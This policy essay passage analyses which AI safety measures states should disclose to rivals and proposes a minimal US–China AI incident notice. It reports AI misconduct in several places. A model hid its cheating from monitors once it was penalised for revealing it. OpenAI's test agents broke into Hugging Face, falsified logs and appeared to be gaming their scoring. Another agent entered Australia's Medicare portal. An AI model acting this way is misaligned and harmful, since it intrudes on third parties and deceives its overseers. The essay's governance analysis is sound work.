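Bucknall and colleagues give reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, as their example of the same effect in AI. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind wanted a way to train a system towards goals that nobody could write as a formula. They showed people pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and asked which clip was closer to the goal. A second model learned to predict the answers, and its predictions became the reward in the robot's training. After about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour, the robot could do a backflip.

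OpenAI reported in 2022 that it had used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to make language models follow instructions. People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Applying RLHF to the full-sized model took about 5 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than 2% of the 3 × 10²³ used to train GPT-3. Any laboratory with a large language model could therefore use the published method to make it far more useful with little extra computation. OpenAI used the same approach for ChatGPT later that year.

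RLHF made models better behaved, but Bucknall and colleagues note that they are still vulnerable to jailbreaking, or tricks that get them to ignore their safeguards. Competitors therefore got most of the commercial benefit but only part of the safety benefit. Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work, defended it in 2023 partly by arguing that simpler methods, such as imitating good examples, worked nearly as well. If he is right, keeping RLHF secret would not have held competitors back for long. A government would still have been wrong to think it was giving away only a safety technique.

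A useful test of whether a safety method is also an algorithmic secret is whether a developer that cared nothing about safety would adopt it. Developers adopted RLHF because it made products people wanted to use, so by this test it was an algorithmic secret, even if its inventors intended it for safety.

### Two methods from 2026

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026), OpenAI made a statement that passes this test. It said that the automated graders that score a model's work during reinforcement learning do not see the model's reasoning.

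A model's reasoning can reveal that it is cheating. In 2025, OpenAI researchers penalised a model whenever its reasoning showed an intention to cheat. The model often went on cheating but stopped writing about it, so its reasoning was no longer a useful warning. If graders never see the reasoning, training puts less pressure on the model to disguise it, and people monitoring the model are more likely to notice a problem.

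The leak is low because a developer interested only in high scores would gain little from this rule. If a Chinese laboratory adopted the same practice, its staff would have a better chance of catching a misbehaving model. Like the basic nuclear lock, the idea can be explained in a sentence. But it offers little reassurance, because outsiders can't see what the graders see, and even a laboratory racing for the lead would want to know when its models cheat.

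Anthropic's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026) is a harder case. It describes AI systems that look for ways to correct alignment failures, in which a model behaves in ways its developers did not intend. A system that can propose a change to a model's training, test it and learn from the result could probably do the same for other goals. If someone replaced the measure of good behaviour with a score in mathematics or programming, the system might help make models more capable.

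A developer indifferent to safety would want such a tool. Even the claim that it works is valuable to competitors, because they can infer that the approach is worth funding. The instructions, software and amount of compute behind it would be much more valuable. The claim may also frighten a rival that worries about AI systems taking over AI research, since it is evidence that they can do some of it reliably. The state could instead keep the system secret and share a particular correction that the system found, provided the correction passed the same test.

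### Why protocols and verification are easier

Bucknall and colleagues think agreeing on a protocol need not advance anyone's models, since a protocol mostly records shared knowledge. Governments can also specify the outcome and leave each laboratory to choose its own method. For example, they could agree that restarting a suspended training run should require more than one person, without discussing the software that enforces this.

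Some common ground already exists. Several leading developers have published safety frameworks that set out how they will identify and respond to dangerous abilities. Others promised to do so after a summit in Seoul in 2024. A think tank under China's industry ministry has issued voluntary safety commitments, and the first 17 companies signed them in 2024. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that governments could set criteria for judging these frameworks and make sure companies keep their promises.

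One argument for joint verification research is that proving a claim usually does not require improving a model. A method of confirming how much compute a training run used, for instance, probably does not affect the model's abilities. If two countries develop the method together, each has more reason to trust the result, and the method is more likely to work with both countries' equipment. Either could try to build in a hidden flaw, but publishing the code and paying outsiders to find mistakes would make this harder.

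There are exceptions. Some mathematical methods of checking a system might reveal properties that its developers did not know about and that a rival could exploit. Designing checks that are built into chips may require detailed knowledge of hardware that both governments consider sensitive.

Bucknall and colleagues insist that the specific measures protecting a laboratory's model weights must stay confidential, but they think rivals could develop common standards for such protection. They cite encryption, where countries have worked together on international standards while keeping their own implementations secure. An outside examiner might then confirm that a laboratory meets a standard without seeing its weights.

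A rival that fears terrorists might steal a dangerous model would welcome such a confirmation. But one that relies on espionage and sabotage, as Hendrycks and his co-authors expect, could be alarmed to learn that a laboratory had become impossible to penetrate.

### Promises that a state can take back

Rules are safe to publish, but they reassure a rival only if the rival expects the state to follow them. In 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which included a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. A rewritten version without that pledge took effect on 24 February 2026. Under it, the company would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

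A foreign government that had relied on the old pledge would have learned that a company can withdraw such a promise when competition makes it inconvenient. The new condition also makes Anthropic less likely to pause as its competitors catch up, which is discouraging for a government that hopes it will slow down. Yet Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model in November anyway. A company may evidently do less or more than it promised, so its promises are a poor guide to its actions.

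Anthropic did change the policy openly. Rivals get a warning if a developer announces that it is dropping a public rule, and California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish significant changes to their safety frameworks, with their reasons, within 30 days after making them. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles required notice earlier, six months before a state could withdraw. If an AI rule had a similar clause, a state that complied with the clause could not finish a forbidden three-month training run until nine months after giving notice, so its rival would have time to respond. A state willing to cheat would give no notice, so the clause helps only if someone can check that states are following the rule.

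Even a truthful promise may not be believed if other states can't check it. In 1982 the Soviet Union declared that it would not be the first to use nuclear weapons. Podvig finds that it had neither the capability nor a plan to launch a first strike against American strategic forces. But the United States thought the new Soviet missiles were meant for such a strike, and the pledge met with considerable scepticism.

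The Soviet leadership's procedures also relied on waiting for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before ordering retaliation, a reassuring practice that it did not try to explain to Washington. In the 1980s, officials discussed a system that could launch a retaliatory strike automatically in a crisis, perhaps with no human involved. The idea did not win enough support, and Podvig concludes that the system never operated that way. He doubts the United States would have believed an explanation of these procedures.

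### Human control of weapons

In November 2024 the presidents of the United States and China agreed to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bucknall and colleagues describe the two countries as also agreeing to avoid integrating AI into nuclear command and control. That would be a much broader commitment, because a president who makes every launch decision could still rely on an AI system to judge whether an attack was under way.

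In November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a further agreement that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had reached in Shenzhen. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes two versions of it from the same interview. Under the first, humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, which would cover a drone choosing a single target. Under the second, no "major military operation" should begin without a human involved, which might not cover that case.

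VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement, so nobody can settle the question by checking the text. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military wants to use AI to make decisions faster than its opponents. He warned that without clear limits on which decisions belong to humans, commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. An officer who approves every recommendation within seconds is technically involved, but that would do little to reassure a rival.

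Inspection would be difficult even if the wording were clear. To prove that a human makes the decision to use nuclear weapons, a state might have to show how its orders travel and who can give them, and an enemy could use that information to plan an attack on its leadership. Coe and Vaynman describe this problem, in which the openness needed to prove compliance would be too dangerous.

The statements are still worth making. Leaders on both sides presumably want to keep control of their own weapons, so they have a reason to comply even if nobody is watching. But a hostile government would want the same thing, so its promise to keep humans in control is weak evidence of whether it plans to race for a decisive advantage in AI.

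### Which precautions to disclose

| Kind of information | Reassurance | Leak | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and thresholds | Low; medium if outsiders can check compliance and changes require long notice | Low | Publish |
| Organisational practice | Low; medium if outsiders can audit it | Low in outline; high with names and schedules | Publish the roles and steps |
| Technical methods | Low | Low if they add nothing to capability; high if they do | Share the former and keep the latter secret |
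| Security measures | Low | High | Disclose only that they meet an agreed standard |

A published rule should be specific enough for an outsider to recognise a violation. "We take safety seriously" is too vague for that. A rule that training stops when a model crosses a stated threshold, and resumes only after an outside office approves, would at least give a whistleblower something definite to report. The state should also publish a rough range for the share of its laboratories' staff and compute that goes to safety. A racing program would be reluctant to devote much of either to work that did not help it win, so a large share would be somewhat reassuring if auditors confirmed it.

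Deciding whether to share a method is hardest when it might slightly improve models but would also prevent a disaster. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of a technique that reliably makes AI systems less likely to copy or improve themselves without human approval. If it worked, the state that invented it would want every laboratory, including its rival's, to use it, and might reasonably accept losing a few weeks of its lead.

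## Notifying a rival of AI accidents

Even a careful laboratory will have accidents. In several cases in 2026, AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into computers their developers never meant them to touch. If American AI agents did this in China, Chinese officials would see an intrusion and might mistake it for an attack. In an accident notice, the responsible state tells the other what happened and that it was unintended.

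### What a notice does

Suppose American AI agents get into a Chinese power company's network. Chinese officials think that 60 of 100 such intrusions would be accidents and 40 would be attacks. They expect Washington to detect and report 36 of the accidents before anyone in China notices. They expect early notice of only 4 of the attacks, because a warning would let the target throw the agents out. If an early notice arrives, the chance that the intrusion is an attack falls from 40% to 10%.

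If Washington explained itself only after Beijing complained, it would call the intrusion an accident in nearly all the real accidents, say 57, but also in most of the attacks, say 32. The chance of an attack would then still be 36%, so Beijing would learn almost nothing from the explanation.

In a similar case in February 2023, the United States announced that it was tracking a Chinese balloon over Montana, and Beijing replied that it was a civilian airship blown off course. Washington called it a spy balloon and shot it down. American analysts later thought the wind might have carried it off its planned route, but by then it was too late for the explanation to help.

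A notice also lets the other side protect itself. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in the early hours of 26 April 1986, and Moscow announced the accident only on the evening of 28 April, after a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. Poland began giving out iodine the next day, eventually to about 18 million people. Iodine protects the thyroid best if people take it just before or within hours of exposure, so a warning on the first day would have made the treatment more effective. After an AI accident, a hospital that knew an agent had been in its records could disconnect its records system and check the files against a backup before doctors relied on them.

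### Two nuclear agreements

In 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to tell each other about certain nuclear accidents. The same agreement included their first promise to give notice of missile launches. After Chernobyl, governments negotiated the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident in a few months, and it came into force in October 1986.

| | 1971 agreement | 1986 convention |
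|---|---|---|
| Members | United States and Soviet Union | More than 120 states |
| Trigger | A possible nuclear detonation that is accidental, unauthorised or unexplained; unidentified objects on missile-warning systems, or interference with those systems | A release of radioactive material, actual or likely, that may cross a border and affect another state's safety |
| Contents | Not specified | Time, place and nature of the accident; facility; cause; what escaped; weather; measurements; protective measures; expected course |
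| Deadline | Immediately | "Forthwith", followed by updates |
| Exempt | Incidents that could not create a risk of nuclear war | Accidents with nuclear weapons, which states may report if they wish |

The public record of the 1971 agreement is thin, and it is hard to tell which messages governments sent because of it. In October 1986 a Soviet submarine carrying nuclear missiles caught fire near Bermuda. Moscow told Washington within about a day and assured it that there was no danger of a nuclear explosion or an accidental launch. The Americans did not need to know what had gone wrong in the missile tube, though they probably had a good idea already.

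An earlier case went worse. In November 1979, data from a training exercise got into the live computers of the American missile-warning centre, which for several minutes showed a massive Soviet attack. Moscow seems to have learned of this from the press, and Leonid Brezhnev wrote to President Carter to complain. The agreement covered false alarms that could create a risk of nuclear war, but it left the Americans to decide whether this one could have, and a government embarrassed by its own mistake can easily persuade itself that there was no risk.

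The 1986 convention has a similar weakness, because it requires notice only of accidents that could do significant harm abroad. In April 2011 Japan released roughly 10,000 tonnes of mildly radioactive water from the Fukushima plant into the sea, and South Korea complained that it had received no warning. Japan maintained that the water would do no such harm. In 2017 monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium, which scientists later traced to the southern Urals. Russia denied that there had been an accident, but it could also have argued that it had no duty to report one, because the amounts in Europe were harmless.

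An AI agreement should therefore use a trigger that leaves less to the sender's judgement, such as "an AI system entered a computer in the other country without permission" rather than "an incident that could cause a crisis". Both nuclear agreements also allow questions. Under the 1971 text, either side may ask about an unexplained nuclear incident. Under the convention, a state that has sent a notice should answer requests for more information as far as it reasonably can. Asking is useful when the victim discovers the accident before the state that caused it does.

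### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, but they have published almost nothing about how it will work. Xiao (2026) writes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that the last round of official talks on AI took place in May 2024, and that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to resume them.

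Washington proposed the incident channel on 20 September, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York. Beijing said much less about that meeting. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) has a single sentence on AI at the end and does not mention a channel. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* that American officials had announced plans for an incident line before the two presidents met.

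The White House announced the agreement on 25 September, and China confirmed it the next day in *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from Xinhua, the state news agency. It lists a dialogue on AI risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and a communication channel for "AI-related incidents". Two days later, a reporter asked whether this was enough to govern AI worldwide. According to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun answered that the United Nations should remain the main channel, but that China was willing to keep talking to the United States.

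Chinese specialists close to the government seem to want fairly concrete measures. Li Yan directs a technology and cybersecurity institute at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a state think tank. She wrote in the Hong Kong outlet HK01 that the two countries could set up a mechanism for risk warnings and incident notices and draw red lines for the most dangerous behaviour. She also described the new dialogue as a continuation of the one their presidents agreed on in San Francisco in 2023, which explains why Beijing speaks of a "next round" while some Western reports call it the first.

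The two governments do not use the same name for the technology. The White House prefers "super intelligence" and claims that both leaders agreed to the term. Mint's *US-China AI hotline* quotes Beijing's reply that it "respects the US side's wording", which is not the same as adopting it. The difference would matter if someone later argued that a fairly ordinary agent was not a superintelligence, so its accidents did not count.

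On 10 November Bessent described the channel as a direct way for the US and China to alert each other to serious incidents, and the dialogue as a way to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that no public statement explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

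The Shenzhen meeting on 19 November did not visibly settle any of this. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) carries Beijing's account, in which Xi called for more communication and coordination on AI safety risks and for AI to stay under human control. The next day Trump announced that the two leaders would set up "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details about the guardrails or when they would be negotiated. The timing was also poor, because three days before the meeting the US Commerce Department had restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* reports that Beijing threatened countermeasures.

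Talks between the two armed forces suggest that the details could take a long time to settle. Defence officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communications, and a group working to prevent unsafe encounters at sea and in the air met in Shanghai later that month. Yet their memorandum on preventing accidents was still unfinished, and disagreements among American officials had slowed progress, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

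Notifying a rival of AI incidents requires deciding what counts as one. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asks whether the word covers a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI, or a market crash. Specialists who spoke to VOA suggest different thresholds. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks a likely trigger is an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

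Triolo's threshold is better for preventing misunderstandings, because an intrusion can look like an attack before it has harmed anyone. Under Chan's threshold, the sender would first have to find out how bad the damage was. But Triolo's lower threshold could produce a great many notices as agents become more common. The two governments could limit the number by excluding cases where an agent only read a page that its owner had forgotten to protect.

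Staffing is just as important as the threshold. After the United States shot down the balloon in 2023, the American defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, who declined. A duty officer who knows only about missiles or ships may also not understand an AI incident. Triolo expects the channel to need dedicated technical staff, perhaps in existing AI safety institutes. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, adds that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly.

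### The break-in at Hugging Face

Two accidents at OpenAI show what a notice would have had to contain and when anyone could have sent it. In the larger one, from 11 to 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking abilities broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and data for developers around the world.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably carried it out, and began to contain them, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR's independent investigation, published on 26 August, found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to work out how the test would score them.

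| Date | Hugging Face | OpenAI | The public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July | Under attack | Running the test | Unaware |
| 16 July | Discloses the attack | Has not yet traced it to its agents | Knows of the attack |
| 20 July | Has already disclosed it | Concludes that its agents were probably responsible | Knows of the attack |
| 26 August | Can read the reports | Publishes its report | Can read how and why it happened |

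If the target had been a Chinese company, Beijing would have seen a coordinated attack by hundreds of agents from American computers and gone at least a week without an explanation from Washington. VOA cites a Reuters report that the agents also falsified logs to hide their activity. Investigators would take that as evidence of intent, because people who break in by accident do not usually try to hide it.

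The US government could have sent a useful notice on 20 July. To do so, it needed to give the dates and the systems the agents had entered, state that neither OpenAI nor the government had ordered the attack, acknowledge that OpenAI was still working on containment, and warn the victim not to rely on its logs. An explanation of the agents' motive could wait for METR's report five weeks later. A rule requiring a full explanation in the first message would have delayed the notice until it was nearly useless.

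Because the actual victim was American, a notification rule based on the computer's location would not have required Washington to tell Beijing anything. But Chinese developers also publish models on Hugging Face, and they would want to know if someone might have tampered with their files. When a service has users everywhere, a prompt public statement reaches the people at risk faster than a message between governments.

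### The Australian Medicare portal

The other accident began in June 2026, when an OpenAI agent opened files on a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August, and the Australian government heard about it on 10 September.

The Australian government therefore found out ten to fourteen weeks after the event. OpenAI itself did not know for at least the first month, and Australia was notified between ten days and six weeks after OpenAI found out. A strict reporting rule could have removed most of the second delay, but only better monitoring at OpenAI or Medicare would have shortened the first.

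A notice in August would have had to identify the portal, the time of access and the files the agent opened. It would also have stated whether the agent had copied or changed anything, whether it could still get in, and that nobody had told it to enter the portal. Australian officials could then have closed the security hole, checked the files and warned patients if necessary. They didn't need to know which model it was or what OpenAI had been training it to do.

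Australia, an American ally, had little reason to suspect an attack, but China would have more. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted by The Straits Times, argues that if agents got into sensitive infrastructure in China or the United States, it is unclear how one government would assure the other that the intrusion was not deliberate. If a Chinese health agency had found the agent's traces in July and Beijing had asked Washington about them, American officials would have known nothing and might well have denied American involvement in good faith. OpenAI's discovery in August would then have made them look like liars. A government asked such a question should answer that it is checking with its companies and will reply by a stated date.

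### A minimal notice

A workable rule would require a notice whenever an AI system developed or run in one country enters, changes or disrupts a computer in the other without permission. The deadline would be 24 hours after the developer had good reason to suspect this, and the sender could mark any field "not yet known". Five fields would be enough:

| Field | What the sender gives | Why the recipient needs it |
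|---|---|---|
| Time | When the system got in and when it was last active | To match the notice to its own alarms and records |
| Systems affected | The organisation and the computers or accounts | To warn the right people |
| Whether intended | Whether the government, the developer or a customer ordered it | To tell an accident from a crime or an attack |
| Whether contained | Yes, no or not yet known, with the time of the last check | To decide whether to shut anything down |
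| Protective advice | Steps to take now | To limit the harm |

The notification's field on intention has to specify whose intention it describes, because a customer may use a company's model to carry out a criminal attack. The customer acts deliberately, but the government can still truthfully tell its rival that it did not order the attack.

A complete notice could be as short as this example: "Between 02:00 and 05:30 UTC on 3 March, an AI agent run by an American company entered the patient records system of a hospital in Chengdu. Neither the company nor the US government intended this. The company stopped the agent at 05:30 and has found no other copies running. The hospital should change its administrator passwords and compare its records with a backup from before 3 March. We will send an update within 48 hours."

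### What to leave out

The sender should leave out three kinds of information:

- **Model design.** The model's size, its training and the safeguards that failed would tell a rival how advanced the program is and how to build something similar. None of this helps a hospital protect its records.
- **Vulnerability details.** The agent may have used a flaw in software that thousands of other organisations run. A rival's intelligence service that learned of the flaw could use it against all of them, including the sender's own agencies.
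- **Detection methods.** A description of how the laboratory noticed the agent would show a spy which kinds of activity it watches for, and so how to avoid notice while stealing weights.

The second item conflicts with giving good protective advice. A victim that doesn't know how the agent got in may fail to keep the next one out, and even an instruction to switch off one feature hints at where the flaw is. If the flaw is only in the victim's own system, such as a badly configured portal, the sender should describe it fully, because nobody else is exposed. If it is in widely used software, the sender should tell the software's maker first and give the victim a temporary measure, such as disconnecting the machine, until a fix is available. That would delay a rival's access to the flaw but might not prevent it. A Chinese rule in force since 2021, for example, requires companies that supply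 network products in China to report flaws in them to the government within two days of learning of them.

It is harder to decide whether to include the date the laboratory discovered the accident. In the Medicare case, that date would have revealed that an agent could enter a government portal and escape notice for at least a month, which is useful to anyone planning a theft. But without it, a recipient who reads in September about something that happened in June will assume that the sender kept quiet all summer. The sender should include the date whenever the gap is longer than a few days, because the recipient will guess that there was a long delay anyway, and an honest explanation makes it less suspicious.

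### False, embarrassing and late notices

A government could attack and then send an accident notice as cover, and it would have good reason to do so if the recipient always believed early notices. In the power company example, an early notice was convincing because Washington would send one for only 4 of the 40 attacks. If Washington sent one for 24 of them, a notice would accompany 36 accidents and 24 attacks, and the chance of an attack would be 40%, the same as before the notice.

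The protective advice limits this kind of abuse. An attacker that accurately describes which computers it has entered and how to remove its agents loses most of what it gained. One that gives false advice risks exposure when the victim finds the agents still active. A false notice could still gain an attacker a few hours, which might be all it needs, so the recipient should start defending itself at once and not stop merely because a notice has arrived. The notice should affect its decision on whether to retaliate, which can usually wait.

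A notice also reveals weakness, because the rival learns that a laboratory lost control of an agent and perhaps that the agent was good at breaking into networks. A government that shares the fears of Hendrycks and his co-authors could find that alarming even if it accepted that the intrusion was an accident. Repeated notices might persuade it that the program was too dangerous to leave alone.

This is the best argument against notices, but it is weaker than it looks because the rival often has the evidence in its own logs and will learn of the accident without being told. It mainly learns from the notice that the other government also knows and is dealing with the accident. Accidents are also hard to keep secret for long. OpenAI published far more about the Hugging Face attack than a minimal notice would contain, and it later publicly paused training after further incidents. The case for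 silence is strongest when an accident left no trace in the other country, and the proposed rule does not require a notice then.

Confidentiality would make governments more willing to report. The 1986 convention allows a state to supply information in confidence, and Triolo told VOA that how long an AI channel lasts will depend on how well it protects sensitive information. Washington would probably stop sending notices if Beijing read one out at a press conference to embarrass the United States.

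In practice, governments depend on private companies to tell them about accidents. If the deadline for notifying a rival starts when the government learns of an accident, months could pass without anyone breaking the rule, as the Medicare case shows. Triolo argues that both countries first need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents. American state laws that require such reports send them to state officials, who do not run the channel with China. The company should have to report within hours to the office that runs that channel, and the time limit for the international notice should start when the company discovers the accident.

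Companies will hesitate to report an accident if doing so exposes them to lawsuits or loses them customers. A government could promise not to use the first report as evidence against the company, while still punishing it for hiding an accident. Letting the company warn the victim directly, before officials agree on the wording, would also be sensible.

On the scales used for other disclosures, a minimal notice rates low for leakage. It rates medium for reassurance if it arrives before the victim finds the intrusion, and low if it follows a complaint. An early notice can convince a rival that a particular intrusion was an accident, but not that the program isn't racing for a decisive advantage, since a racing program would also have accidents and want to avoid a war over one. States should still send these notices, in confidence, to every country whose systems an accident has reached. Washington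 and Beijing could each begin before they agree on thresholds, since either can send five lines of text through its embassy.

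## Totals, ranges, delays and added noise

A state can leave secrets out of a short accident notice, but a rival has to see some version of a figure, such as the number of AI chips in a country, to be reassured by it. The state can make the figure less revealing by publishing only a total, rounding it or giving a range, publishing it late, or adding random noise.

### Warheads, missiles and aerial photographs

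Until 3 May 2010, the United States had not published the size of its nuclear stockpile for any year after 1961. That day, the U.S. government's *Increasing Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2010) put the stockpile at 5,113 warheads as of September 2009 and gave yearly totals back to 1962. Officials at the press briefing would not say which types of warhead the total included, how many were active or how many were in Europe, according to the Department of Defense's *DOD Background Briefing on Declassification of U.S. Nuclear Stockpile* (2010).

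Some intelligence officials objected even to releasing the total number of warheads. According to the blog Arms Control Wonk (2010), they argued that a country trying to build a bomb could divide the American plutonium stock by the number of warheads and learn how little plutonium a warhead needs. The administration replied that several websites already gave the average as about 8.8 pounds (4 kilograms), as The Week's *Counting up the nukes* reports. Kristensen noted in *United States Discloses Size of Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* that the total itself was only 87 warheads away from an estimate he and his colleagues had made the year before.

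The disclosure therefore leaked little, but the Pentagon's hope that other countries, particularly China, would follow has mostly not been met. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025) describe a trend towards secrecy in *Status of World Nuclear Forces*, which they keep up to date. The United States stopped publishing its total in 2019 and has published it only intermittently since, most recently reporting 3,748 warheads for September 2023. Britain stopped publishing figures for its operational stockpile in 2021, and France announced in early 2026 that it would stop too. A state that publishes its number of AI chips should not count on other states publishing theirs.

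New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, let the two countries publish totals while sharing the details privately with each other. Article VII, in the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* (2010), let each side publish how many warheads, missiles and bombers it had deployed, but neither could publish the coordinates of bases, site diagrams or the identifiers of individual weapons unless both agreed. Twice a year they exchanged longer lists, which Kristensen, in *New START Data Exchange*, says were classified. The first published totals, from February 2011, showed 1,800 American warheads on 882 missiles and bombers, and 1,537 Russian warheads on 521, as Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. These totals showed that Russia was already below the treaty's limits of 1,550 warheads and 700 missiles and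 bombers, without revealing where any of the weapons were.

The treaty's inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, and the treaty ended on 5 February 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). Defense Daily reported that after the Russian suspension, Washington withheld its detailed update from Moscow but still published its totals. HSToday's *U.S. Releases Nuclear Weapons Data, Urges Russia to Reciprocate* gives them as 1,419 warheads on 662 missiles and bombers. Without inspections, these totals were much weaker evidence than before. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) reports that Donald Trump turned down Vladimir Putin's offer to keep to the limits. In Shenzhen in November 2026,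 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping agreed only to hold a dialogue on nuclear risks.

The Open Skies Treaty of 1992 restricted the sensors rather than the published figures. Members could photograph one another's territory from the air at a resolution no finer than about 30 centimetres, which is enough to tell a tank from a truck. Bucknall and colleagues note that the country being photographed could inspect the aircraft before the flight to check that it carried only the agreed sensors, or could supply its own aircraft. The United States left the treaty in 2020 and Russia in 2021. Commercial satellite images are now about as sharp as those photographs, and Epoch AI uses them to count cooling fans, so the same limit would hide very little about a data centre.

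### What two totals reveal together

Suppose a state publishes its national total every quarter, and the total rises from 900,000 to 1,000,000 H100-equivalents. Satellite images show that one large site opened in those three months. A rival can subtract one total from the other and conclude that the site holds about 100,000, a method statisticians call differencing.

The result is approximate, because other sites may have added or retired chips in the same quarter, but it could still be far better than what the rival had. Two exact totals would have removed much of the uncertainty in Cottier and Bye's estimate for Huawei's campus at Horinger.

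The American warhead figures have the same weakness. In 2010 the government kept the exact number of retired warheads waiting to be dismantled secret, saying only that there were "several thousand". But it published the size of the stockpile and the number of warheads dismantled for each year. From September 2003 to September 2009 the stockpile fell by 4,914, while the United States dismantled 2,288 warheads. Warheads that leave the stockpile join the queue for dismantling, so at least 2,626 must still have been waiting. The true number was probably higher, since Kristensen's estimate of all American warheads implies about 4,500. At the briefing, one official admitted that reporters could more or less work out the overall total.

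Percentages can reveal a total too. In March 2014, when the U.S. government had published no new stockpile figure for four years, a senior official said that the nuclear stockpile had fallen by 85% from its peak of 31,255 warheads. ExchangeMonitor's *Expert* (2014) reports that Kristensen estimated from this that 4,688 remained. Six weeks later, the government's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2014) gave the official number, 4,804. If the official had rounded to the nearest whole percent, the remark implied a stockpile of between about 4,532 and 4,845 warheads, a range of only 313.

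### How wide a range has to be

The state with the new site could publish ranges with fixed boundaries in place of exact totals. The rival would then learn the following:

| Width of each range | Range before | Range after | Possible growth | Highest total to allow for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 900,000–950,000 | 1,000,000–1,050,000 | 50,000 to 150,000 | 1,050,000 |
| 100,000 | 900,000–1,000,000 | 1,000,000–1,100,000 | Almost 0 to 200,000 | 1,100,000 |
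| 400,000 | 800,000–1,200,000 | 800,000–1,200,000 | None, or up to 400,000 | 1,200,000 |

With the narrowest ranges, the total skips a whole range, so the rival knows that the country gained at least 50,000. If a range's width is at least the size of the new site, the total can move up by one range at most, and that single step could mean that the country gained almost nothing. The width should therefore be at least the size of the largest site the state wants to hide. A width of 100,000 is enough for a site of 100,000, but a site of 400,000 requires the widest ranges in the table.

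A cautious rival will plan for the top of the range, which with the widest ranges means 1,200,000 chips when the state has 1,000,000. That extra 20% is small, since Ho and colleagues estimate that algorithms improve by that much in about five weeks. It matters only if the largest number of chips the rival would tolerate is between 1,000,000 and 1,200,000.

The greater loss is that the rival can no longer see growth. If the total started near the bottom of the range, the state could add almost 400,000 chips without changing the published figure. Fudenberg and Koh's models suggest that restraint depends on noticing quickly when the other side speeds up. A range wide enough to hide a large site from a saboteur will also hide an equally large build-up from a worried government. I don't see how any choice of width would solve this. The state has to show growth by some other means, such as letting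 inspectors count chips at a few sites.

A range also reveals more when the total crosses a boundary. If the state publishes every month and the figure changes from "800,000–1,200,000" to "1,200,000–1,600,000", the rival knows that the total has just passed 1,200,000. Publishing once or twice a year makes this estimate less precise. Different offices also need to use the same boundaries. If one ministry reports 800,000 to 1,200,000 and another reports 1,000,000 to 1,400,000, a reader who sees both knows that the total is between 1,000,000 and 1,200,000.

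A state can also publish only a ceiling. France declared in 2008 that its arsenal would include fewer than 300 warheads. A ceiling is simple and hides changes beneath it, but raising it attracts attention. Britain had planned to cut its stockpile to no more than 180 warheads by the mid-2020s, but in 2021 it announced that the ceiling would rise to 260. Other governments had to treat this as a possible build-up, whether or not Britain had made any new warheads.

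### Publishing late

The American warhead totals of 2010 and 2014 were each about seven months old when they were published. Such a delay protects information that goes out of date, such as when a training run will finish. It does much less to hide the size of a data centre, because the site will still be there when the figures appear, and a rival can subtract old totals as easily as new ones.

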